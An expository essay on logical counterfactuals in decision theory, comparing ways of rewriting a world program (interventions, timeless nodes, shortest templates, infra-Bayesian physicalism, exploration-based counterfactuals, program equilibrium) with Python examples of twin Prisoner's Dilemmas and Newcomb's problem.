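Icard gives the example of an exam for which the students have forgotten their pencils. There are enough spares for everyone, so all the students are prepared. Would they all have been prepared if five more had turned up? It depends on why there were enough pencils. Here are two programs for 20 students:

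```
students = 20
pencils = students
prepared = pencils >= students
```

```
students = 20
pencils = 20
prepared = pencils >= students
```

Both end with the same values. But if we hold `students` at 25, everyone is still prepared in the first program and nobody is in the second. (In Icard's story, if there are too few pencils, nobody gets one.)

The same difference separates a twin from an opponent that always cooperates:

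```
def U1():
    a = A()
    b = a
    return PD(a, b)

def U2():
    a = A()
    b = "C"
    return PD(a, b)
```

If the agent cooperates, both programs return 2. Holding `a` at D correctly gives 1 in U1() and 3 in U2(). Replacing every provably equivalent subprogram gave 1 in both, which is wrong for U2().

Now suppose the author works out the second player's move first:

```
def U3():
    b = A()
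    a = b
    return PD(a, b)
```

Holding `a` at D leaves `b` at C, so U3() gives 3 where U1() gave 1. The agent's decision in U3() is arguably stored in `b`, and holding `b` at D gives 1 as before, but the definition of an intervention doesn't identify which variable stands for the decision. If the program has the lines `a = A()` and `b = A'()`, the familiar substitutions correspond to interventions on `a`, on `b` or on both.

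Intervening inside the agent's code doesn't single out one rewrite either. Suppose A() ends by writing its choice to a variable called `result`. If both players write to the same `result`, fixing it at D changes both moves. If each call has its own `result`, we still have to decide whether to fix one or both. Programming languages allow both arrangements, and programmers choose between them for reasons unrelated to decision theory.

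### When holding a variable changes too much

An intervention can even fail to give a rewrite. Icard describes two neighbors, Bea and Cam, who would both like to help Alf if Alf were in trouble. Each looks once to see whether the other is already on the way, and prepares to go if not. As a program:

```
if trouble and not cam_goes: bea_intends = True
if trouble and not bea_goes: cam_intends = True
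bea_goes = bea_intends
cam_goes = cam_intends
```

Every variable starts as False. If we hold `trouble` at True, both neighbors go. If we hold both `trouble` and `bea_goes` at True, Cam sees from the start that Bea is on the way and stays home. So if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not go. Ibeling and Icard point out that the two leading accounts of such statements don't allow this combination. One evaluates the statements in the most similar possible worlds where the supposition is true, and the other evaluates them by solving Pearl's equations for cause and effect.

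In this example, holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway can change the outcome. Suppose Alf is in trouble, and Bea's going is the agent's action. Both neighbors go. But holding `bea_goes` at True from the start keeps Cam at home, so the resulting function F gives the wrong outcome even for the action the agent takes. F(A()) = U() fails, so F isn't a rewrite.

The problem disappears if the program writes each variable only once, before anything reads it, because holding a variable at its actual value then changes nothing. Ibeling and Icard accept that attaching times to the variables would block their example, but they think requiring this of every model is excessive. It seems fair to require it of a rewrite, because the definition's only condition is that the rewrite gives the correct outcome for the actual action.

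Icard also uses interventions to define a causal graph for any program. One variable directly causes another if some change in the first changes the second while all other variables stay fixed. A search through pairs of interventions will eventually find such a change if one exists, but Icard proves that no procedure can always tell when none exists. For example, in the line `y = f(x)`, x is a cause of y unless f ignores its input, which no program can detect for every f. So the graph is well defined, but an agent can't always work out what its action affects.

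### One node for one computation

Timeless decision theory adds a new variable to deal with the question of which one to hold fixed. Yudkowsky introduces the theory with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected both, transistor by transistor, but hasn't done the multiplication and knows only that the answer is 669,186 or 669,168. The observer gives each screen a 50% chance of showing 669,186.

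In an ordinary causal diagram, the calculators are connected only through the factory that made them. Once the observer knows the complete state of each machine, the factory provides no further information. The diagram therefore makes the two screens independent, with a 25% chance that both will show 669,186. But the chance is 50%, because the two machines are doing the same multiplication. Yudkowsky corrects the diagram by adding a node for the result of the abstract calculation, with an arrow to each screen.

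An agent that uses timeless decision theory represents its decision as a node of this kind, and evaluates an action by setting the node to that action. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the node to the agent's choice and to the predictor's simulation. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the arrows run to both players' moves, which gives PD(x, x).

This partly meets Drescher's demand for a justification, because the argument for the node is about prediction and doesn't mention choice. Anyone who bets on the two screens needs the node. Yudkowsky imagines a causal theorist, Bob, who has watched a thousand rounds of Newcomb's problem. When Bob sees the next player take only the opaque box, he correctly expects it to contain a million dollars. On his own turn, he switches to a diagram in which the choice and the contents are unconnected. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should be a special case.

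But Bob can accept the extra node and still take both boxes. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the diagram contains a node for the computation's output and a separate node for each player's move. If the agent cooperates, setting the output to D changes both moves and gives a payoff of 1, while setting only the first player's move to D leaves the copy's move at C and gives a payoff of 3. Yudkowsky agrees that someone can use these diagrams to calculate probabilities without following the timeless rule for choosing.

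The case for setting the output depends on what the agent knows while it is deciding. The agent knows that the two players run the same computation, so it knows that they can't move differently. If the agent in fact cooperates, a world in which both defect is also impossible, but the agent doesn't know that yet. In Yudkowsky's terms, the causal agent imagines worlds that are knowably impossible, while the timeless agent imagines worlds that it doesn't know to be impossible. This is a better argument than the complaint that causal reasoning involves an impossibility, because it gives a reason to prefer one impossibility to another. It applies only while the agent doesn't know its own action, and only to copies that it has recognized.

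The diagram also doesn't determine which computations should share a node. Yudkowsky lets two computations share one when the agent can prove that they return the same answer, even if one is much faster. He gives a predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000 its own node, with an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction. One reason for that direction is that if someone changed the agent's computation, the predictor would change its simulation, but changing the simulation wouldn't change the agent's computation. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what would happen if a computation were different, and we were supposed to get such claims from the diagram. Yudkowsky calls the reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that causal networks are the wrong tool for uncertainty about mathematics.

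The philosopher William MacAskill raises a related problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He argues that the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 would have completely different mathematics, and therefore completely different laws of nature, and might contain no atoms. An agent that imagined such a world for every action it doesn't take could never compare its options. Timeless diagrams avoid this problem because setting a node changes only what its arrows lead to, but whoever draws the arrows must still decide what depends on the agent's choice.

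### Repeated code in a causal diagram

One can also draw the diagram directly from the program, without adding a node. Each step of the calculation becomes a node, with arrows from the values it uses, and each call to a function becomes a copy of that function's piece of the diagram. A recursive function may produce an infinite diagram, but the diagram still has a short description because it repeats one piece.

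In the Fibonacci sequence, fib(1) and fib(2) are 1 and each later number is the sum of the two before it. A simple program for fib(5) adds fib(4) to fib(3) and returns 5. It computes fib(3) twice, once directly and once as part of fib(4). Suppose fib(3) were 11 instead of 2. If both results change, fib(4) becomes 12 and the program returns 23. If only one changes, it returns 14.

Both answers are correct, but to different questions. The answer is 14 if the question is about a cosmic ray striking one of the two calculations, and 23 if it is about the number fib(3). The diagram gives a definite value for each intervention, but it doesn't determine which intervention "if fib(3) were 11" refers to. If a programmer saves time by storing fib(3) and reusing it, there is only one calculation to change, and 23 is the only possible answer. The compiler had the same effect on the twin Prisoner's Dilemma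 when it computed the players' common move only once.

A diagram doesn't need variable names, so renaming the variables in a copy doesn't change its part of the diagram. An agent could therefore find its copies by looking for repeated parts. This works only for copies that take the same steps, because a program that reaches the same move by another method produces a different part.

Repetition also makes a diagram shorter to describe, because a description can specify the repeated piece once and use it twice. In such a description, the two players are a single item. Perhaps the right rewrite is the one that comes from the shortest description.

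### The shortest rewrite

Preferring short rewrites is a natural way to exclude contrived ones, such as the rewrite of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma with a payoff of 100. The two tests below are worked examples, not published proposals.

The first test picks the shortest program F for which F(A()) = U(). If the agent cooperates with its twin, `return 2` qualifies, and it is shorter than any program containing the payoff table. If the agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, the test picks `return 1000000`. Both programs return the same value whatever the agent does, so all actions look equally good.

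The shortest rewrite isn't always a constant. If the agent takes the 10 in the 5-and-10 problem, `return x` is one character shorter than `return 10`, and it is also the right rewrite. If the agent takes the 5, `return x` and `return 5` are the same length. It would be strange if the correct account of the agent's options depended on the number of digits in the payoff.

The comparison also depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of a text's shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of symbols, however long the text is. This makes length a useful measure for long texts, but the rewrites here differ by a few characters, so changing the language can easily reverse their order.

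The second test is stricter because a rewrite must account for the whole text of the world program. A template is a set of instructions that prints the text of U() exactly when given the agent's source code. The supplied code doesn't count toward the template's length. Each insertion of that code takes one symbol, and the template must spell out everything else. When the shortest template is given the one-line program `return x` instead of the agent's code, it prints a new world program, and F(x) is the value that program returns.

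Suppose the agent's code is 1,000 lines long and its opponent is a verbatim copy. A template that inserts the supplied code in both places needs only the payoff table and a few more symbols, while one that inserts it once must also include the other copy's 1,000 lines. The shortest template therefore inserts the code twice, so F is PD(x, x). The constant `return 2` is no longer a candidate, because it doesn't print the text of U().

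This test also gives the right answer for amount(), the edited version of the agent that fills the opaque box. The shortest template inserts the supplied code and makes the same edits. When we supply `return 1`, the edits turn it into `return 1000000`, so taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. When we supply `return 2`, taking both yields $1,000. The rules that replace only copies of the agent give the wrong answer here.

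Other opponents are harder, as the table shows for an agent with 1,000 lines of code.

| Opponent | What the template needs for the opponent | F(x) | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | one more insertion | PD(x, x) | C |
| Copy with renamed variables | an insertion and a list of names | PD(x, x) | C |
| Copy scrambled by a 300-line program into 4,000 lines | an insertion and the scrambling program | PD(x, x) | C |
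| Copy scrambled by hand, with thousands of arbitrary changes | the scrambled text, if a list of changes would be longer | PD(x, A'()) | D |
| Independently written program with the same behavior | the whole program | PD(x, A'()) | D |
| Always cooperates | `return "C"` | PD(x, C) | D |

The test fails most clearly on an independently written program. Suppose a programmer works from a description of what the agent does and writes a program that makes the same move as the agent in every game. The two texts have nothing in common, so the supplied code doesn't shorten the template, and the test recommends defection even if the agent has a short proof that the two programs compute the same function.

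Letting the template print any program provably equivalent to U() would not fix this, because `return 2` is such a program and the test would again select the constant. Requiring only the right output makes the test too permissive, while requiring the exact text makes it depend on how somebody happened to write the code.

The test also has a sharp threshold. As arbitrary changes accumulate one at a time in a verbatim copy, the list of changes eventually becomes one symbol longer than the altered text. If the agent cooperates, F(D) then jumps from 1 to 3, though the copy still makes the same move. MacAskill similarly objects that, in a series of processes each slightly more like a genuine predictor than the last, functional decision theory must at some point switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one.

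Readers of MacAskill's critique replied that any rule for choosing has switches like this. A traveler comparing two hotels switches when one price rises past the other. But the hotels are about equally good at that point, so a small mistake about the price makes little difference. In the template test, though, the estimated payoff of defecting triples when the description grows by one symbol. A measure of how much one program depends on another could make the change gradual, but a template can't partly insert the agent's code.

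Shared text isn't always a sign of dependence either. If the agent and an unrelated payroll program both contain the same 600-line sorting library, the shortest template copies those lines from the supplied code. When we supply `return x` instead, the template has no such lines to copy, and F has no value. Requiring a template to use all of the agent's code would solve this, but it would also exclude an opponent that combines half of the agent's code with new code.

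No program can find the shortest description of every text, so an agent would have to use the shortest template it had found so far. It would probably miss an encrypted copy of itself.

### Computers in a world without source code

All these rules start with a text that somebody wrote, but the physical world has no such text. The Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a simple model of this difficulty. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. People have built working computers out of patterns in this grid.

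Suppose two such computers on a grid each run the agent's code and play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The world program consists of the rule for updating cells, the starting pattern, and a line that reads the payoff from certain cells. It contains no call to A(), and the agent's source code doesn't appear in it.

Interventions on cells are still well defined. Holding the cells that display the first computer's move in the pattern for D leaves the second computer unchanged and gives the causal answer. Getting PD(x, x) also requires knowing that the second group of cells computes A(). If the designers used a program that converts source code into cells, a short template could contain that program and use it twice. If the pattern came about some other way, it isn't clear what would make it true that the cells compute A().

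MacAskill argues that no fact beyond our choice of interpretation determines which algorithm a physical device is running. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator returns the negative of each answer, and the two run different algorithms. If the foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. If MacAskill is right, whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm also depends on how we interpret the predictor's symbols, and functional decision theory has no definite recommendation even when the predictor simulates the agent.

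One reader answered that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their states and outputs correspond exactly, and that this is enough. If the agent outputs "two-box" and its simulation outputs "deux boites", the agent can still work out what follows from each choice. This seems right about the minus sign. The program amount() doesn't return the agent's action in any notation, but its output still varies with the agent's output. We can tell whether one output determines the other, which is what matters, without deciding whether the two algorithms are the same.

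The more serious part of the objection is that correspondences are too easy to find. MacAskill notes that most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to steps of a program, and that many mappings are possible. If some process in the US economy happened to correspond to the agent's algorithm, supposing that the agent chose differently would also mean supposing a different economy. In an extreme case, one could write a table pairing a thousand ticks of a clock with steps of the agent's deliberation, and under that mapping the clock would be running the agent.

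There are two natural ways to exclude the clock. One is to limit the length of the mapping, since the clock's table is as long as a record of the deliberation, while a single sentence translates the foreign calculator's signs. This again requires choosing a threshold and a language. The other way is to require the correspondence to hold for different inputs. If someone pressed other keys, a real calculator would go through other steps, but the clock would tick as before. This requirement doesn't assume an answer to the question about fixed programs, because pressing other keys is at least possible. It is less useful for an agent program with no inputs, like A().

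Another commenter on MacAskill's essay thought that we already need facts about which computations are running, for example to say whether an organism is suffering, and that a successful account should not imply that every physical process runs many algorithms at once. The commenter also suggested that logical counterfactuals might be subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian. That would make the indeterminacy less worrying, but two agents could then use different rewrites of the same world without either making a mistake.

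### Which programs does a world run?

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives a formal answer. The agent's hypotheses cover both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, and an operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the world runs. The agent can look for its own source code among those programs, so it doesn't need to be told where it is.

Kosoy explains the idea to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. When the agent doesn't know how likely something is, it uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each policy by its worst expected result in the set. To suppose that a program returns 0, the agent keeps only the distributions that give no probability to any other output. The world is running the program if the physical world looks different under different suppositions about the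 output. If the physical possibilities under each supposition don't overlap at all, the world is certainly running it. If they are the same, the agent has no reason to think the world is running it. A partial overlap gives a probability that it is.

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the hypothesis is that both players' screens show whatever A() returns. The physical world then differs depending on whether A() returns C or D, so it is running A(), and the payoffs are those of PD(x, x). This still works if the opponent runs an independently written program, as long as the hypothesis rules out the two programs returning different moves. The agent might learn from a proof that they return the same move.

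This approach doesn't require counting copies. Kosoy considers the number of copies undefined, and asks us to imagine two servers running the same program in different rooms, then in the same room, and then a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. There is no clear point at which two copies become one. The definition requires only that something physical vary with the program's output, so it doesn't matter whether a modeller would call one function twice or write it out twice. It also deals with the clock, since under a simple hypothesis about clocks, the ticks don't depend on what the agent decides.

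But the hypothesis has to specify which screens depend on what A() returns. Under a rival hypothesis, the first screen shows what A() returns and the second always shows C. If the agent cooperates, both hypotheses predict the same two screens, but under the rival the payoff is PD(x, C), so the agent should defect. Kosoy would start with a prior that favors simple hypotheses and allows any link between programs and physics, then use evidence to narrow down the hypotheses. That could work well for players with a long record of matching moves in different situations, since the matches would be a coincidence under the rival hypothesis. In a single game between programs without inputs, no observation can distinguish the two hypotheses, so the choice between them depends on which is simpler under the prior.

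The agent also has to be uncertain about its own action in the right way. If its hypothesis implies that A() returns C, then every distribution in the set gives D zero probability, so the agent has nothing to evaluate when it supposes that A() returns D.

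## Can the agent choose a rewrite by its results, or ask a different question?

An agent that can't tell which rewrite is correct might still be able to tell which one works best. It has to compare the payoffs it would get by acting on each rewrite, not the payoffs the rewrites assign to actions, because some assign 100 to defecting. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who follow PD(x, x) get 2 each, and two who follow the causal rewrite, PD(x, A'()), get 1 each. By this test, PD(x, x) is better than the causal rewrite but no better than PD(A(), x), which also leads both players to cooperate.

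### Counterfactuals as part of a plan

Nisan developed this idea for thin counterfactuals, which are all those that fit the agent's probabilities. The simplest definition applies when the action and outcome are independent and all outcomes are equally likely. A thin counterfactual then assigns each action a permutation, or reordering, of the outcomes. Undoing the actual action's permutation and then applying another action's gives the outcome that would have happened under that other action. In the coin example, both guesses get the permutation that changes nothing if the coin is held fixed. If the XOR is held fixed, only "heads" gets the permutation that swaps the two sides. A more general definition holds fixed a hidden variable that is independent of the action but, together with it, determines the outcome.

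To choose among these by their results, an agent needs evidence about the actions it doesn't take. It can get this by exploring, which means occasionally acting at random, but this causes problems with predictors. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem can't tell when the agent will explore, the boxes hold the same amounts whether the agent takes one or both, so taking both looks better by $1,000. If the agent decides early whether to explore, a predictor can take that into account. But by the time the agent acts, it knows whether it is exploring, and if it isn't, the other actions have probability zero again.

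Nisan turned this into a test in *An environment for studying counterfactuals*. The agent receives an observation that reveals whether it is exploring, and a prior that correctly describes the whole situation, including the agent's own behavior. It returns an estimate of the utility of each action. The environment usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. A good agent gets high utility and accurately estimates the utility of the action it takes, and its other estimates don't count. An agent that ignores the observation can estimate the utility of every action but wastes information, while one that updates on everything it sees ends up dividing by zero.

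Nisan's first solution, in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, tried to combine an early stage of reasoning, before the action is known, with later knowledge of everything else. It would use only the later information that is independent of the action. Nisan then added a note that the article had major flaws. The theorem and examples worked only with a different measure of information, and much depended on choosing a variable well.

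The replacement has a hidden state, with all states equally likely. The observation encodes this state, along with whether the agent is exploring and which action it is trying. The agent can work out the part about exploration from its prior, but it doesn't know which observations go with the same state. A thin counterfactual is a guess about which ones do, matching each ordinary observation with one exploratory observation for each action.

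To evaluate an action when it isn't exploring, the agent uses the matching to infer the state, forgets the observation but remembers the state, and then asks what the action yields in that state. If it never takes the action there by choice, the answer comes entirely from the matched exploratory observation. For every matching, the agent calculates the utility it would expect, before seeing any observation, if it always took the action that looked best. It then uses the matching with the highest expected utility.

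This could seem to reward wishful thinking. Suppose there are two states and two actions:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 10 | 0 |
| Action b | 9 | 1 |

The agent should take a in state 1 and b in state 2. But a matching that confuses the two exploratory observations of a gives an estimate of 10 for taking a in state 2. The damage is limited because the prior describes the agent's actual behavior. If the agent often took a in state 2, the prior would include the bad results. The estimate for a falls below 1, the value of b, once the agent takes a in state 2 more than about 4.5ε of the time, which is 0.45% if ε is 0.001.

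Nisan's first theorem is that, when the agent isn't exploring, its estimate for the action it takes is off by less than 4√ε times the maximum utility, with probability at least 1 − √ε. If ε is 0.0001, the error is under 4% of the maximum at least 99% of the time. The second theorem is that the agent gets the highest utility any agent could get, given that it sometimes has to explore. This is slightly too strong, because the proof treats the estimate for the chosen action as exact, while the first theorem shows only that it is approximately right. In the example, the agent has to take a in state 2 occasionally, because otherwise it would still expect 10 under the wrong matching. The loss shrinks to zero with ε, so the result is nearly right for an agent that rarely explores.

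The theorems assume a correct prior, a state that is independent of exploration, and a utility that depends only on the state and the action. There is also a correct matching, which the environment uses and the agent doesn't know, but the theorems don't show that the agent finds it. In the example, if the agent confuses the two exploratory observations of b, then b appears to yield 1 in state 1 instead of 9, but the agent still takes a. Good results are therefore evidence for a matching only when a mistake in it would change what the agent does.

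Nisan's agent does less well on harder problems. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks the agent for money after it loses a coin toss. The predictor would have given the agent a larger sum for winning if it was disposed to pay after losing. Nisan's agent refuses to pay, which Nisan counted as a failure. The approach also hasn't yet produced an answer in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, the case that started the dispute. Nisan didn't know how the agent would do there, because stating the game in this setting might require a more general definition of a thin counterfactual.

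*Troll Bridge* describes a problem in which an agent can be punished for exploring. The agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. If exploring counts as a dumb reason, an agent that has crossed only by exploring will conclude that crossing is fatal. Nisan's framework can't express this problem because its utilities don't depend on why the agent acted. Nisan still expected that a version of the agent adapted to the problem would avoid crossing. A possible remedy, which Nisan hadn't worked out, is to explore at every stage of reasoning, so that if the troll punishes exploration at one stage, exploration at the previous stage succeeds.

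One reader of Nisan's test called exploration a hack. In a game with many rounds, trying a bad option can teach the agent something useful for later rounds, but here the agent makes a single decision and explores only so that its estimates are defined. The reader thought an agent should be able to rely on the uncertainty it naturally has before it finishes thinking. Nisan agreed that exploration was a hack, but thought the source of the uncertainty was a separate question from how to form counterfactuals.

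*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives up on a correct procedure. It allows a very broad range of counterfactual beliefs and looks for a few coherence constraints on them, like the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. On this view, the argument against crossing the bridge fails, because an agent that has proved that crossing leads to disaster might still cross.

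### If the agent had different code

With these approaches, we still ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The trouble comes from adding that its code would have been the same. On a view called policy-dependent source code, the code would have been different, because one piece of code can't produce two policies. Suppose a robot reads that its code is A and then turns left. If it had turned right, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been something else, say B. This is a possible world, in which the robot reads "B" instead of "A".

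The view also deals with spurious proofs, which rely on a proof that the agent's code returns a certain action. If the agent would have had different code had it acted otherwise, it can accept that proof and still ask what the other action would have led to, so it doesn't need a rule that makes it take any action it proves it won't take.

On this view, what the robot reads about its code in the morning depends, oddly, on what it would do in the afternoon. The defender of the view accepts this rather than say that there is no fact about what would have happened, only an agent's uncertainty before it acts. On that alternative, someone with a faster computer may already know the action, so for them every conditional about the other actions is trivially true. That makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well.

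One objection is that many programs turn right, and the view leaves open which of them B is. Its defender conceded this but added that it doesn't matter in most problems. It can matter a great deal in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where we need to know whether the second player would also have had the new code.

Demski worried instead that a world where the agent's code is different might differ in other ways too, since its programmers must have written something different, and so on back to different physical laws, starting conditions or chance events. Suppose an agent has turned left many times and always received 10. A world in which its code makes it turn right after all that experience could be very strange, and perhaps turning right gives 100 there. The agent would then turn right in the real world, for no good reason. Demski imagined alternative versions of the agent with built-in exceptions,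 such as one that turns right whenever it has done so less than a tenth of the time. If a tenth of these versions live in worlds with unusually high rewards, the agent might never learn to turn left more than about 90% of the time.

The defender replied that it is even stranger to suppose that a reward-maximizing program turned right, and that it is easier to believe the agent was never such a program. Demski found the view more plausible after this reply but still expected the problem to remain. The defender also acknowledged that the view resembles evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would indicate about the world, including what sort of agent performed it.

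Another reader suggested making B as similar to A as possible, changing only what it does in this situation. This keeps the rest of the world ordinary and picks out B almost uniquely, but it doesn't explain how the programmers came to write the exception. A troll could also treat a hard-coded exception as a dumb reason for crossing.

### Someone else in the agent's place

reavowed also wanted to avoid impossible suppositions, and proposed asking what would happen if an agent with a different algorithm were in the same situation. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea. Their variant goes through other decision functions, works out how well it would do by using each of them, and imitates the best. They rejected it because of Newcomb's problem. The predictor predicts the variant, and not the function the variant is thinking about using. To keep the prediction in line with the choice,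 the variant has to imagine a predictor that examines the variant and sees it behave like the other function. That again supposes that a fixed program returns something it doesn't return.

reavowed's answer was to remove the original agent from the imagined world. The agent has a model of the world that includes the agent's own decision function. For each action, it constructs a new function that returns that action in the situation at hand and otherwise does what the old one does. It then replaces the old function with the new one throughout the model. Predictors in the new model predict the new function. Nobody has to assume what the new function returns, because anyone can read its code.

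A respondent thought that any agent that simulates its options needs to do something like this. If it runs a separate simulation for each of ten actions, at most one can show a future that contains the agent as it really is. The agent must drop the statement "this future contains me" from the other nine, or they will contain contradictions.

This answers Yudkowsky and Soares if the predictor examines whatever program it is given, since replacing that program changes what the predictor examines. It isn't enough in world2(), where the predictor is a separate piece of code that already existed. The agent has to know to replace that code too, and reavowed's rules for finding such code ran into the difficulties with equivalent programs.

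In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz suggests that an agent considering an act could make a more modest supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem". Such agents are possible, even if they don't follow functional decision theory, and Schwarz sees no reason to hold fixed that the chooser follows it. An agent that has read its code knows the supposition is false, but people often suppose things they know to be false, and this one is at least possible.

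Schwarz avoids impossible suppositions for several reasons. Someone who supposes that a function has the wrong output presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that the supposition is false, so the person's degrees of belief no longer obey the rules of probability. It is also unclear whether supposing that functional decision theory recommends a different act in this problem would change what it recommends in other problems. If it would, an agent might choose an act because of benefits that come from a different choice in another problem.

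Supposing that the whole theory made a different recommendation can also change too much of the past. In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so the theory tells him to have children. If he supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who doesn't have children, his father's decision seems to stay the same.

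But supposing something possible doesn't by itself favor cooperation. Schwarz holds that when causal theorists consider another act, they too imagine a possible world, in which the chooser's decision function returns that act while the contents of the boxes stay the same. The supposition "I am the kind of agent who defects" is compatible with having a twin of either kind. Schwarz thinks the player should defect.

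### Imitating a simpler program

In a tournament, a program can find out how other programs would do in its place. *Decision Theories*, a series of posts, presents several decision theories as programs in such a tournament. Two programs, X and Y, each receive the source code of the game and of the other program.

The first attempt at timeless decision theory considers, for each action, a constant program that always takes that action. X works out how Y would respond to each constant program and takes the action of the one that would do best. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can easily tell what a constant program will do. The program that takes only the opaque box would get $1,000,000 and the one that takes both boxes would get $1,000, so X takes only the opaque box. X never has to suppose that it does something it doesn't do, because it reasons about programs that do take those actions.

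This design defects against itself. Suppose Y is the same program as X. If Y plays against a program that always cooperates, it compares 2 for cooperating with 3 for defecting, and defects. If Y plays against a program that always defects, it compares 0 with 1, and also defects. X therefore calculates that always cooperating would yield 0 and always defecting would yield 1, so it defects. Y does the same, and each gets 1. The constant programs are bad stand-ins for X because Y gains nothing by cooperating with an opponent whose move doesn't depend on Y's.

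The design can also lose in Newcomb's problem. A predictor might be able to analyze the constant programs but not X, which is more complicated. X would then take only the opaque box and find it empty. To prevent this, the next version of X tries to prove, before it imitates a program, that Y's real move against X will give X at least the payoff that the program would get. This check protects X from being exploited, but two copies still defect.

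What restores cooperation is a larger set of programs to imitate. These work out the opponent's move and respond to it by a fixed rule. With two moves there are four such rules, and against an opponent that uses the finished design they do as follows:

| Rule | Its move | Opponent's move | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | D | 0 |
| Always defect | D | D | 1 |
| Match the opponent | C | C | 2 |
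| Do the opposite | C | D | 0 |

Cooperating with the matching program gives a better result, for the same reason that taking one box does when a predictor anticipates the choice. X therefore tries to imitate the matching program and checks whether Y will cooperate with X, while Y makes the same check on X. If X could prove that Y cooperates, X would cooperate, Y's check would succeed, and Y would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a proof that Y cooperates therefore exists, so both cooperate. Against a program that always cooperates, X still defects and gets 3.

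The post that presents this result opens with a warning that the main result is flawed as written, though its author later found a fix. One reader noticed that if X cooperates, the conclusion Y checks is true, but Y also needs to be able to prove it. Nesov explains in a footnote that the existence of a proof isn't enough, because a program may stop searching before it finds one. The players could consult an oracle for provability, but then they wouldn't be ordinary programs. They could search forever, but then in many games they would never act. Or somebody could calculate how long the shortest proof can be and give the players enough time to find it.

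A more basic objection is that someone must divide the world into X, other agents and "dumb matter" before X starts. X knows which program to replace with a simpler one because the tournament gives that program a designated place. The objector thought the world doesn't divide so cleanly, and that the theory should at least acknowledge the problem of finding oneself and other agents in the world.

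### Finding oneself by code or by origin

Updateless decision theory usually solves that problem by quining. The agent has its own source code, looks for programs in the world that match it, and treats their outputs as its own. But the same code can turn up in places that have nothing to do with the agent. This costs an agent $1,000 when the predictor always simulates that kind of agent, whoever the player is, so the agent would rewrite itself before the game if it could.

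Alternatively, the agent can identify itself by its origin. The world then contains a builder, a program that returns the agent's program. The agent compares the utility it would expect if the builder had returned different programs, and acts as the best of those programs would. The predictor in this case simulates the same kind of agent whatever the builder does, so an agent that reasons this way takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

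The two methods also disagree about some twins.

| Why the second player has the same code | Agent looks for its code | Agent looks to its builder |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copied the finished agent | C | C |
| Someone copied the builder, and each builder made a player | C | C |
| Coincidence | C | D |

A builder has no reason to make an agent that cooperates with a program that would have existed unchanged whatever the builder made. This distinction is sensible, but it isn't represented in U(), because the text PD(A(), A'()) is the same in all three rows. An agent that identifies itself by its origin therefore needs a longer world program that includes its history.

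The predictor can also simulate an agent that uses this new theory. The theory then recommends taking both boxes, the opaque box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The theory's proponent defended this result by arguing that the box would be empty whatever agent the builder made, so no other agent would have done better. A critic replied that the box is empty only because the theory recommends taking both, and that an agent using the right theory should get the million. They disagreed about what makes a theory correct. The proponent held that the correct theory is the one a rational builder would install in this situation, taking the predictor's simulation as given.

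Referring to the builder doesn't remove the original difficulty either. The builder is also a program, and it returns one fixed program. A reader pointed out that an agent with more computing power than its builder could run the builder and see what it returned. The agent would then have to work out what to expect if the builder had returned something else, knowing that it didn't. The proponent suggested evaluating the options with only as much computing power as the builder had, so that the agent doesn't use what it could learn about its own origin.

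## Does cooperation need a canonical rewrite?

A programmer outside the game doesn't face this difficulty, because they can run every program they are considering. Since the 1980s, researchers have looked for programs that a selfish player could submit to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and that would cooperate after reading each other's source code. The programs they found don't contain a rewrite of the world program, and the best of them never check whether the opponent is a copy.

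### Choosing a program instead of a move

In this version of the game, each player submits a program, which receives the other player's program as input and returns C or D. X(Y) is the move that program X makes when its input is the source code of Y. The first player gets PD(X(Y), Y(X)). Once both players have submitted their programs, this expression has no inputs left, so it is a world program like U().

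A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could get a higher payoff by replacing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium, just as mutual defection is an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

Tennenholtz also gave an example of a program that can cooperate. It compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because submitting a different program physically changes the opponent's move.

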